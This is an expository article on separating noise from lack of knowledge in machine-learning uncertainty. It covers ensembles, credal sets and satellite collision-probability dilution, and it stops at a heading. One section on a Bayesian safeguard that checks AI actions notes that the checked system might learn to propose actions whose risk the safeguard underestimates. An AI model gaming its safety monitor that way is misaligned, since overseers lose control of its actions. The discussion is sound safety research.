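Suppose a vehicle approaches a person at the kerb who has raised a hand, and its model outputs a 50 per cent probability that the person will step onto the road. From this number alone, the controller cannot distinguish noise from lack of knowledge. If half of all people who make this gesture step out, the uncertainty is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more examples would not reduce it. It is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, if everyone who makes the gesture behaves the same way but the model has seen too few examples to learn which way.

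### Two ensembles with the same average

Engineers usually separate noise from lack of knowledge with an ensemble and Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 if the event is certain or impossible, and 1 if $p$ is 50 per cent. If an ensemble has $M$ members whose probabilities $p_m$ average $\bar p$, the split is

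$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) explains that the members' average entropy serves as an estimate of the noise because, if we knew which member was right, only that member's entropy would remain. The rest of the total entropy measures how far the members' outputs diverge from their average, and researchers commonly interpret it as lack of knowledge.

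| Outputs of the four members | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

For a single decision, the split makes no difference to a controller that minimises the expected cost. Suppose again that needless braking costs 1 and a collision costs 10,000. The expected cost of driving on is

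$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m 10{,}000\,p_m = 10{,}000\,\bar p = 5{,}000$$

for all three ensembles, while braking costs 0.5. Simeone derives the general result, which is that the best action on average depends only on the averaged prediction. Weytjens (2025), in *Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter, likewise concludes that the total usually matters most in practice. An automated vehicle should hand control back to the driver whether an unfamiliar object appears on the road or it suddenly starts to snow.

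### A race car that slows down when unsure

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, built a race car that acts on a single entropy figure. A classifier sorts camera images of the track ahead into seven layouts, from a hard left turn to a hard right. It can assign belief to a set such as "medium or hard left" as well as to single layouts. The software converts these beliefs into one probability per layout, computes the entropy and adjusts the speed that the planner requested:

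| Entropy | Share of the requested speed |
|---|---|
| below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% |

Seven equally likely layouts have an entropy of 2.81 bits. An entropy of 2.2 bits corresponds to between four and five equally likely layouts, so the car keeps its full speed even when the classifier is quite unsure.

On an ordinary track, the car slowed mainly in tight or ambiguous sections, sometimes almost to a standstill. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it drove slowly for much longer and often nearly stopped. The classifier labelled 75.5 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent for an ordinary neural network. But Manchingal and colleagues do not report how often the car left the track with and without the rule, so the gain in safety is unknown.

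Entropy also doesn't measure how dangerous a mistake would be. When the classifier mistook a hard right turn for a medium right, the average entropy was 2.45, which would have reduced the car's speed to 60 per cent. When it made the more dangerous mistake of confusing a hard right with an easy left, the average was only 2.31, which would have reduced the speed to 80 per cent.

### What the split can change

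Separating noise from lack of knowledge matters when the controller can do more than brake or drive on. Suppose the vehicle can ask a remote operator what the raised hand means. If two members output 0 per cent and two output 100 per cent, the operator's answer removes all doubt. The vehicle then brakes only if the person is going to step out, and the expected loss from needless braking falls from 0.5 to 0. If all four members output 50 per cent and are right, the operator cannot help. Engineers can use the same reasoning to decide whether to collect more training images of the gesture.

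Lack of knowledge also makes errors repeat. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each meet such a person once, with a 0.1 per cent chance of collision each time. The expected number of collisions is one, whatever the source of the uncertainty. If the source is noise, the collisions are independent, and the chance of more than five is about 0.06 per cent. If the 0.1 per cent is instead the probability that the model always misreads the gesture, there will be either no collisions or, if nobody stops the fleet after the first, 1,000.

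Reporting noise and lack of knowledge separately can also help the controller decide when to use a fallback value. If the model has learned from many noisy cases, its probabilities may be well calibrated, and the controller can use them to weigh the consequences of each action. Disagreement between ensemble members makes their average doubtful, which is a reason to use the fallback value.

There is some evidence that separate estimates of noise and lack of knowledge can provide different information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses separate parts of a model to estimate lack of knowledge from ensemble variance and noise from a learned ambiguity value. The variance helped identify wrong predictions. The ambiguity value was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions, but it reflected how ambiguous the input was.

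### Noise for one model, ignorance for another

If the vehicle waits one second, the person will either start walking or stay put. An image taken then can remove uncertainty that a model with only the first image would have to treat as noise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. It concludes that the distinction between noise and lack of knowledge is unambiguous only within a chosen model.

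The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* cites two engineering researchers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. They consider labelling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic a subjective choice, which modellers use to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

The model's form causes a similar ambiguity. Suppose engineers model friction as a straight-line function of water depth when the true relationship is curved. Collecting more data won't remove the resulting error, so some researchers count it as noise. Others count it as lack of knowledge, because a more flexible model would remove it.

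Despite these objections, the distinction can be useful for a particular machine. Differences between tyres are noise to a friction model with inputs only from the road, but the model could learn their effect if leading trucks transmitted their tyre type. Engineers can report noise and lack of knowledge separately as long as they state which inputs and which kind of model they assume.

### Where the entropy measures go wrong

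Even for a fixed model, disagreement between ensemble members can be a poor measure of lack of knowledge. It is zero when the friction models all make the same prediction for a surface that was in none of their training data. A subjective-logic opinion would have a large uncommitted mass for that surface.

Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner with no information about a probability, for which every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible. The formula assigns 0.72 bits to noise and only 0.28 to disagreement. Disagreement reaches its maximum of 1 bit when only 0 and 100 per cent remain plausible, although either value would mean that the outcome is not random. They conclude that the disagreement term measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

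Disagreement also depends on where the probabilities lie. It is 0.04 bits when they are spread evenly between 30 and 70 per cent, but 0.07 bits when the same spread runs from 0 to 40 per cent.

Adding the two parts also causes a problem when the learner has no data. Its lack of knowledge and the total should then both be at their maximum, so if they use the same scale, the noise term must be zero, however noisy the outcome is. The noise term is therefore only an estimate that depends on what the learner knows. In three of the four cases tested by Wimmer and colleagues, it started high and fell as the training set grew, although the true noise in the data stayed the same.

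In practice, estimates of noise and lack of knowledge often rise and fall together. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports rank correlations between the two of 0.8 to 0.999 for twelve methods. The training method may matter, since *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.985 for a pretrained model but 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

One alternative replaces entropy with variance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes such a measure for each possible label:

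$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the members' outputs, which does not change if they all shift by the same amount. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), this split avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. This is only partly true of the examples above, because the learner with no knowledge has a variance of 1/12, still well below the 1/4 of an ensemble split between 0 and 100 per cent.

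### Small ensembles and small risks

A controller with a strict threshold deals mostly with low probabilities, where a small ensemble can hardly register disagreement. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of noise and disagreement. For an ensemble of $M$ members, the impossible combinations all have a noise term of at most $1/M$ bits, or 0.25 bits for four members.

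Suppose four members output an average collision probability of 0.1 per cent. They disagree most when three output 0 and one outputs 0.4 per cent. The total uncertainty is then 0.0114 bits, of which only 0.0020, or 18 per cent, counts as disagreement. With 1,000 members, one could output 100 per cent and the others 0 for the same average, and all of the uncertainty would count as disagreement.

This helps to explain why the measured disagreement between members shrinks in larger networks, which tend to be more confident. In tests by Christensen and colleagues, disagreement fell to about 20 per cent of the total uncertainty for the largest networks. Using more members raised this share, but each one adds computation.

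### Measuring uncertainty by its cost

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories are too few for everything researchers want to express. They start from the decision and define uncertainty as the expected cost of the best available action. If the action is a guess and the cost is the squared error, this gives the variance. Another cost function gives entropy. For the choice between braking and driving on, it gives

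$$h(p) = \min(10{,}000\,p,\; 1-p)$$

The function $h$ is highest near $p = 10^{-4}$, where the vehicle is about to switch from driving on to braking. At $p = 0.5$, where entropy is highest, $h$ is only about half as high, because braking is clearly right.

The function also separates noise from lack of knowledge more usefully than entropy does. For the members with outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 per cent, the uncertainty of the average is 0.999, because the vehicle would brake, almost always needlessly. If the correct member were known, the vehicle would brake only for the fourth, and the expected cost would fall to 0.249. About 75 per cent of the uncertainty is therefore reducible, compared with 18 per cent when entropy is used.

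This calculation assumes that one of the members is right and that each is equally likely to be. In reality, the reducible part depends on what data the engineers will collect and how the model learns from them. Bickford Smith and colleagues show with simple simulated models that disagreement can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. Even so, disagreement was better than total entropy for choosing training examples. They suggest that it reflects how much the model would learn from the next few examples, which is what matters when choosing them.

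*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also derives measures of noise and lack of knowledge from an expected loss. Both can be computed from the model alone, without labels. Another term, which compares the model with reality, is usually unknown, so both measures can be low even when the model is wrong.

### Checking the split with two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to compare the split between noise and lack of knowledge with reality. In its example, a model estimates from X-ray images whether a broken bone needs a cast, and outputs 50 per cent for a large group of images. Either every image is ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it is not. With one label per image, half the labels are "cast" in both cases, so ordinary calibration data cannot distinguish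 them.

With two independent labels per image, we can tell whether the images are ambiguous or clear. The two labels differ for half of the images if every image is ambiguous, and for none if every image is clear. In general, two labels for an image with probability $p$ of a positive label differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the share of differing pairs estimates the noise term of the variance split.

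Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if the range of probabilities it outputs for a group of cases matches the range of true probabilities in that group. They prove that such a model's noise estimate is correct on average over the group, whatever the data distribution. The rest of the uncertainty comes from real differences between cases that the model treats alike, such as when it gives wet and dry concrete the same error rate.

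The method needs several independent labels for the same input. Several doctors can judge one X-ray, but a patient's health outcome occurs only once, as does a pedestrian's decision to step out. For friction, engineers could have several trucks brake on the same stretch of road within a few minutes to measure how much friction varies under the conditions given to the model.

### Credal sets

A controller can also receive a range of probabilities that represents lack of knowledge. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it.

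In *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) build a credal set from an ensemble. If three models give rain a probability of 20, 10 and 70 per cent, the range for rain is 10 to 70 per cent. The credal set contains every distribution that stays within the range for each class. In their experiments, this method helped detect unfamiliar images better than the original ensembles did.

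If all four ensemble members output 50 per cent for the person at the kerb, the range contains a single distribution, while outputs of 0 and 100 per cent give a range from 0 to 100 per cent. A range can be narrow when all members are missing the same information, so it is not guaranteed to contain the true probability.

Robust optimisation picks the action with the best worst-case average over the set $\mathcal{P}$:

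$$a^* = \arg\max_a \;\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[\,u(s,a)\,]$$

Under this rule, lack of knowledge can change a single decision. Suppose three members give a collision probability of 0 and one gives 0.02 per cent. The average is 0.005 per cent, so driving on has an expected cost of 0.5, compared with 1 for braking, and a controller that minimises expected cost drives on. The robust controller brakes, because driving on has an expected cost of 2 in the worst case within the set.

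### How wide the set has to be

Engineers can obtain a guarantee by building the set from observed frequencies. Simeone explains that the frequencies alone are not enough because, with a large data set, the average utility calculated from them is higher than the true value about half the time, and a controller that relies on it then performs worse than expected.

The remedy is to include every distribution within a radius $r$ of the observed one, measured by total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For $n$ independent cases, $|S|$ possible outcomes and a confidence level of $1-\delta$, the radius is

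$$r = \sqrt{\frac{|S|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the set contains the true distribution, the true average performance is at least as good as the worst case over the set. Therefore, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the chosen action performs on average at least as well as calculated.

With two outcomes, 1,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is about 0.047. If 10 of the 1,000 cases were harmful, the controller has to allow for a risk of 5.7 per cent, compared with about 1.7 per cent under the exact binomial bound.

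The radius is so large mainly because it does not depend on the observed frequency. It has to be large enough for a true probability of 50 per cent, where the frequency in 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. At a true probability of 1 per cent, the standard deviation is only 0.3 points. The formula also allows for errors in both directions. A version that allows only for underestimating the risk gives 4.9 per cent instead of 5.7.

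The radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the engineers would need about 45,000 cases to reduce the margin to the 0.7 percentage points that the binomial bound gives with 1,000. The radius also grows with the number of outcomes. If the engineers divide the leading truck's friction into 100 levels, the radius is 0.19 for 1,000 cases. In the worst distribution in the set, 19 per cent of the probability can then shift to the highest friction, at which the leader stops in the shortest distance, so the following truck would have to keep the worst-case gap.

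Other measures of distance are less cautious. Simeone cites a proof that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the least cautious choice for large samples. It accounts for frequencies varying less near 0 and 100 per cent. A standard one-sided bound based on this divergence gives an upper limit of about 2.0 per cent for the risk in the example.

The binomial bound is enough for choosing between braking and driving on, since driving on is dangerous only when the collision probability is high. A credal set is more useful when several outcomes affect the actions differently, for instance when swerving avoids a pedestrian but endangers a cyclist. Its guarantee covers every action at once, including one the controller selects after seeing the data.

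### Blocking an action when a plausible theory predicts harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar caution to AI systems in general. They propose a safeguard that checks each action before the system takes it. The safeguard keeps a list of theories about how the world works, and each theory has a posterior probability, meaning its probability after taking the observed data into account. For a proposed action, every theory gives a probability of harm:

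| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9.9% | 5% |
| D | 0.1% | 90% |

The average probability of harm is about 0.7 per cent, so a safeguard that uses the average and accepts up to 1 per cent would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the risk is 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues use the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories, so their safeguard blocks the action.

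The safeguard ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha$ = 1 per cent, A, B and C are plausible, but D is not.

The guarantee requires that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory (its probability before any data). Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories is never below the true probability of harm, whatever the action. If each of the four theories started at 25 per cent, $\alpha$ = 1 per cent is small enough for 95 per cent confidence.

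The proof uses the fact that data are seldom strong evidence against the theory that generated them. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it exceeds $\alpha$, and the true theory remains among the plausible ones. The observations don't have to be independent, so the guarantee still holds when the system's own actions influence what it observes. Such influence can invalidate a conformal guarantee.

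Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The reward of an action depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories. If the reward exceeds a limit, the game ends with an explosion, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 steps.

With a very small $\alpha$, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were few but rewards were low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a safeguard based on the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A guarantee at 95 per cent confidence would require $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which would make the safeguard overcautious.

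The accepted risk per action must also be much lower than the accepted risk per game. If every action had a 10 per cent probability of harm, 93 per cent of 25-step games would end in an explosion, even if the safeguard knew the true theory.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. Four theories or 1,024 are easy to list, but nobody can list every theory of how a city's traffic or an economy works. Longer lists also lower each theory's prior, which lowers the largest permitted $\alpha$. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so overcaution may persist even with more data. Bengio and colleagues regard finding a limit on this overcaution as an open problem.

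The data must also contain information about harm. As long as the records are correct, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both among the plausible theories. If the theory that predicts actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the safeguard can block the first attempt to tamper.

For realistic problems, a neural network would have to estimate the posterior probabilities and search for the most cautious plausible theory. The guarantee does not cover the network's errors, and the AI system being checked might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

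## Can poorer data make a system look safer?

Under most of the definitions so far, less data makes a controller more cautious. The upper bound on the error rate rises, a credal set gets wider, and the truck keeps its worst-case gap. A probability calculated from a wide distribution can instead make the controller less cautious. The best-documented case comes from spaceflight, where operators decide whether to move a satellite out of the way of another object, often debris.

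Manoeuvring a satellite to avoid a collision uses fuel and interrupts its work, but a collision can destroy the satellite and leave debris that endangers others. To decide whether to manoeuvre, operators use radar and other tracking data to predict where the satellite and the other object will be when they are closest, and how uncertain that prediction is.

### How operators calculate a collision probability

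Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, describe the standard calculation. It looks at the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion, with one object at the centre. The other object crosses this plane at a single point, and the two collide if that point lies within a disc around the centre. The calculation uses three lengths:

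- $R$ is the radius of the disc, which is the sum of the two objects' radii.
- $D$ is the estimated miss distance, from the centre to the estimated crossing point.
- $S$ is the standard deviation of the estimate, here assumed to be the same in every direction within the plane.

The software puts a normal distribution around the estimated crossing point. The collision probability $P_c$ is the share of this distribution that lies inside the disc. If $S$ is much larger than $R$, the density hardly varies across the disc, so $P_c$ is roughly the density at the centre times the disc's area:

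$$P_c \approx \frac{1}{2\pi S^2}\,e^{-D^2/(2S^2)} \cdot \pi R^2 = \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\,e^{-D^2/(2S^2)}$$

For an estimated miss distance of $D = 5R$, the exact values are:

| Standard deviation $S$ | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| $R$ | 0.001% |
| $1.6R$ | 0.2% |
| $3.5R$ | 1.5% |
| $20R$ | 0.12% |
| $100R$ | 0.005% |

With precise data, the objects will almost certainly miss each other. As $S$ grows, more of the distribution reaches the disc, and the probability rises until $S$ is about $D/\sqrt{2}$, or $3.5R$ here. Beyond that, the probability falls because the distribution spreads so thinly that less of it lies inside the disc. This decline is called probability dilution.

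Operators usually see this effect in reverse, as tracking improves. A week before the encounter, $S$ is large and $P_c$ is low. Better tracking first raises $P_c$ and then, in most cases, makes it fall sharply. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) mentions the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example of this behaviour.

### A direct hit that cannot raise the alarm

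For a given $S$, the collision probability is highest when the estimate points to a direct hit, with $D = 0$:

$$P_{\max} = 1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}$$

At $S = 10R$, the calculation always gives at least 99.5 per cent confidence that the objects will miss, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues write that $S/R$ is typically above 10, because satellites are metres across and the uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres.

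The NASA team that assesses collision risks for the agency's satellites treated a $P_c$ above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. An estimated direct hit reaches this threshold only if

$$\frac{S}{R} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 4.4 \times 10^{-4}}} \approx 33.7$$

With a combined radius of 5 m, no estimate can raise the alarm while $S$ is above about 170 m.

Collisions can also go undetected when $S$ is below this limit. If the true miss distance is zero, the estimated miss distance comes entirely from measurement errors, and it exceeds a distance $d$ with probability $e^{-d^2/(2S^2)}$. The same factor appears in the formula for $P_c$, so $P_c$ is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and $P_{\max}$. It therefore falls below a threshold $t$ with probability of about $t/P_{\max}$. For the NASA threshold, this probability is 9 per cent at $S = 10R$ and 35 per cent at $S = 20R$, in line with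 the detection rates of 91.2 and 64.8 per cent that Balch and colleagues calculated.

Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 estimates for a direct hit with $R$ = 10 m and $S$ = 100 m. In 2 per cent of them, $P_c$ was below 10⁻⁴, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. Operators who expect to miss one collision in 10,000 with this threshold would therefore miss 200. A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the share of missed collisions still depends on $S$, which varies between encounters.

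### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 100 per cent. When poor data give little support to "collision", the rest of the probability goes to "no collision". They say a method suffers from false confidence if it is almost certain to give a high probability to some particular false claim.

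Their theorem says that this happens with any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution with a bounded density, as most Bayesian methods do. Let $\theta$ be the true value, and choose any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1. There is then a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ and for which

$$P\big(\text{Bel}(A) \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge p$$

Here $\text{Bel}(A)$ is the probability that the method gives to the false claim "the true value lies in $A$", and $P$ refers to the random errors in the data. The proof takes four steps:

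1. The highest density of the method's distribution depends on the data. Choose a number $\eta$ that this peak does not exceed with a probability of at least $p$.
2. Draw a region $B$ around the true value with a volume of $\alpha/\eta$.
3. Whenever the peak is at most $\eta$, the region $B$ gets a probability of at most $\eta \times \alpha/\eta = \alpha$.
4. The claim that the true value lies outside $B$ is false, but it then gets a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

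False confidence is often harmless. A normal distribution for friction with a standard deviation of 0.04 has a peak density of about 10. It therefore assigns a probability of at least 98 per cent to the claim that the friction is not between 0.799 and 0.801, even if the true value is 0.800, but no controller acts on that claim. For satellites, however, the small region $B$ can be the disc in which they collide. Balch and colleagues accept that engineers have to check in each application whether an affected claim matters, and they expect the problem to be worst where failure corresponds to a bounded region.

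The truck is much less exposed to this problem, because a large part of the possible friction range is dangerous. If the friction estimate is 0.80, the probability of a friction above 0.85 rises from 11 to 31 per cent when the standard deviation grows from 0.04 to 0.10. Even if every value from 0.1 to 1.1 were equally likely, that probability would be 25 per cent, far above any acceptable uncertainty.

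More data does not generally remove false confidence, because the false confidence theorem holds for any sample size. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) raises particular concern about small samples, where researchers may wrongly rely on large-sample results under which Bayesian and other methods usually agree.

### Moving whenever the ellipsoids overlap

To fix this, Balch and colleagues require that the probability of giving a false claim a belief of $1-\alpha$ or more is at most $\alpha$. Confidence regions, which are areas that contain the true position at a chosen confidence level, meet this condition. A region supports only claims that are true everywhere inside it, so if it includes both collisions and misses, neither the claim that there will be a collision nor the claim that there will be a miss gets any belief.

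The operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and moves the satellite if the ellipsoids overlap or come within the combined radius of the two objects. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations contains its object with 99.9 per cent confidence. A collision can go undetected only if at least one ellipsoid does not contain its object, which happens in at most 0.227 per cent of cases, however large the uncertainty is. This limit assumes that errors are normally distributed and have no systematic bias. An overlap means only that the data do not rule out a collision, so operators can collect more tracking data before they decide.

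Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, measured what such a rule would cost. They used about 11,000 encounters of twelve NASA satellites at an altitude of around 700 km and counted how many of the diluted ones would require a manoeuvre:

| Time of the decision | $P_c$ above 10⁻⁴ | Highest possible $P_c$ above 10⁻⁴ | 95% ellipse touches the disc |
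|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day before | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days before | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days before | 59 | 111 | 378 |

The rule in the third column shrinks the uncertainty in the calculation until $P_c$ peaks, then uses that peak value. It roughly doubles the number of manoeuvres, while the ellipse rule multiplies it by 6 to 10. Using 90 or 99 per cent ellipses made relatively little difference.

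The ratio is even larger in newer data. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, tested ellipses of three standard deviations on encounters from 2018 to 2023. At altitudes of 600 to 800 km, the ellipse rule would have required each satellite to move 75 to 90 times a year, instead of once or twice under the usual threshold. Between 350 and 500 km, where air drag makes orbits harder to predict, it would have required about 230 to 250 manoeuvres a year instead of seven or eight. Hejduk and Snow consider the ellipse rule's demands too high for operators in both bands. In the higher band, dilution may have changed the decision only about once per satellite per year, which they think operators could handle as an exception.

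### The case for accepting diluted probabilities

Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low but diluted $P_c$ is not evidence of safety. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has checked. They still recommend treating a diluted $P_c$ like any other, because a manoeuvre has its own risks and should require clear evidence of danger.

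Hejduk and colleagues also point out that about 500,000 pieces of debris are at least 1 cm across, large enough to end most missions, but the catalogue at the time contained only about 22,000 objects. They therefore see an encounter with unclear data as a small addition to the risk that operators already accept from everything they cannot track. The comparison is limited because operators can order more measurements of a tracked object or move out of its way, but can do neither for untracked debris.

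### Is the probability itself at fault?

Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, argue that dilution is not a paradox. In their model, the two objects are on fixed paths, so the true collision probability is either 0 or 1, whatever the quality of the data. $P_c$ is an estimate of that probability, so it changes with the data. As the measurement errors shrink, $P_c$ approaches 1 if the objects will collide and 0 if they won't.

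Elkantassi and Davison find that $P_c$ tends to be too low, which is a different fault from the one Balch and colleagues identify. Random errors in two directions make the estimated miss distance $D$ longer on average, because the mean of $D^2$ is the square of the true distance plus $2S^2$. For a direct hit with $S$ = 100 m, the estimate is typically around 140 m. Elkantassi and Davison therefore recommend drawing conclusions about the miss distance instead of $P_c$. On either account, a low $P_c$ is weak evidence of safety.

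Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the problem to converting a distribution of positions into a distribution of distances. They replace the latter with a confidence distribution, which looks like a Bayesian result but is built so that its one-sided intervals contain the true distance as often as stated. The confidence in a collision is the probability that, if the true distance were $R$, the estimated distance would be at least as large as the one observed. With $R = 2$, $S = 2.5$ and $D = 5$, this confidence is 22 per cent, while $P_c$ is about 5 per cent.

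In the simulations, the true distance was 1.99, so the satellites barely collided. The confidence distribution gave more than 95 per cent confidence in a miss for only about 5 per cent of the data sets, whatever the noise. The usual calculation did so more often as the noise increased.

In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply that this protection covers only one-sided claims, such as "the distance is below 2". If the true distance is 2, the false claim that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5 still tends to get high confidence. They concede that satellite operators care only about a one-sided claim, so a confidence distribution can work for this decision, but using the same distribution to answer other questions is dangerous.

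Lee and Lee (2023), in *POINT MASS IN THE CONFIDENCE DISTRIBUTION*, defend the method further. Its distribution can put a positive probability on a distance of exactly zero, so it has no bounded density and the theorem does not apply. They also argue that guarding against every possible false claim, as Balch and colleagues want, makes decisions about satellites uniformly worse. But the point about zero doesn't remove the counterexample, because the true distance there is 2 and noisy data still give little confidence to the range from 1.5 to 2.5.

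### What a prior would change

Bayesians can answer that $P_c$ is only as good as the prior distribution behind it. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman show that the standard formula follows from Bayes' theorem if every crossing point is equally likely beforehand. Elkantassi and Davison note that, on an infinite plane, this prior amounts to believing that the other object will pass infinitely far away. Critics of Bayesian methods don't object to better priors. In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, Martin (2019) says that anyone with genuine prior information should use it, and his criticism concerns cases where there is none.

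If the prior matches the real frequencies, a diluted probability can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to detect any collision. Suppose the true crossing points are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 1,000$R$, so that one encounter in a million is a collision. With $S = 100R$, $P_c$ never exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁵. An alarm threshold of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ therefore misses every collision, because the measurements are too poor to identify any of them.

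Morris and colleagues doubt that the even prior matches reality. Having no reason to favour one crossing point over another does not make all of them equally frequent. They combine the collision probabilities of the Hubble telescope's encounters from 2021 to 2024 into a total of about 1.2 per cent, but warn against reading this as 12 collisions in 1,000 repetitions.

Carpenter and colleagues tried two other priors. One restricts the even prior to the region that operators search for encounters, which usually changes little. The other, estimated from past encounters, gave surprisingly short miss distances, perhaps because of numerical problems.

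### Limiting the chance of missing a collision

Carpenter and colleagues propose to limit the probability of a missed detection, meaning that operators dismiss an encounter that is really a collision. They start from the assumption that the objects will collide and test whether the data contradict it. With equal uncertainty in all directions and an estimate outside the disc, the simplest version of their test computes

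$$p = e^{-(D-R)^2/(2S^2)}$$

This P-value, $p$, is the probability that errors would put an estimate at least as far from the true crossing point, in standard deviations, as the actual estimate is from the nearest edge of the disc. If operators dismiss an encounter only when $p$ is below $\alpha$, they miss at most a fraction $\alpha$ of collisions, whatever the value of $S$.

For $D = 5R$, the P-value is 0.03 per cent at $S = R$, 52 per cent at $3.5R$ and 98 per cent at $20R$. It keeps rising as the data get worse, so there is no dilution. A P-value of 98 per cent means only that the data cannot rule out a collision, not that one is likely.

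Carpenter and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 1 per cent, because collisions are so rare. If one encounter in a million is a collision and operators miss 1 per cent of these, an undetected collision happens once in 100 million encounters.

They altered each of 19,317 recorded encounters to create one artificial hit and one artificial miss, then compared the P-value with $P_c$ on the results. Both measures separated hits from misses well when the misses were far from the hits. When the misses were close to the hits, the P-value (here from the method of Elkantassi and Davison) detected more hits for the same number of false alarms.

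Almost all real encounters are misses, so false alarms matter more than they did in this balanced test. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the simple version of the test dismisses an encounter only if $D$ is more than $R + 3.03S$. This is the same as requiring the 99 per cent ellipse not to touch the disc, so the number of extra manoeuvres should be similar to what Hejduk and colleagues found. Carpenter and colleagues also expect more false alarms, and want the method tested on a large set of historical encounters before anyone adopts it.

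Hejduk and Snow suggest comparing rules by a satellite's lifetime collision risk as well as by the number of manoeuvres. If debris models give a lifetime risk of 4 × 10⁻⁴ from trackable objects, and a rule detects 90 per cent of collisions in time, the remaining risk is 4 × 10⁻⁵.

### Collision probabilities on the road

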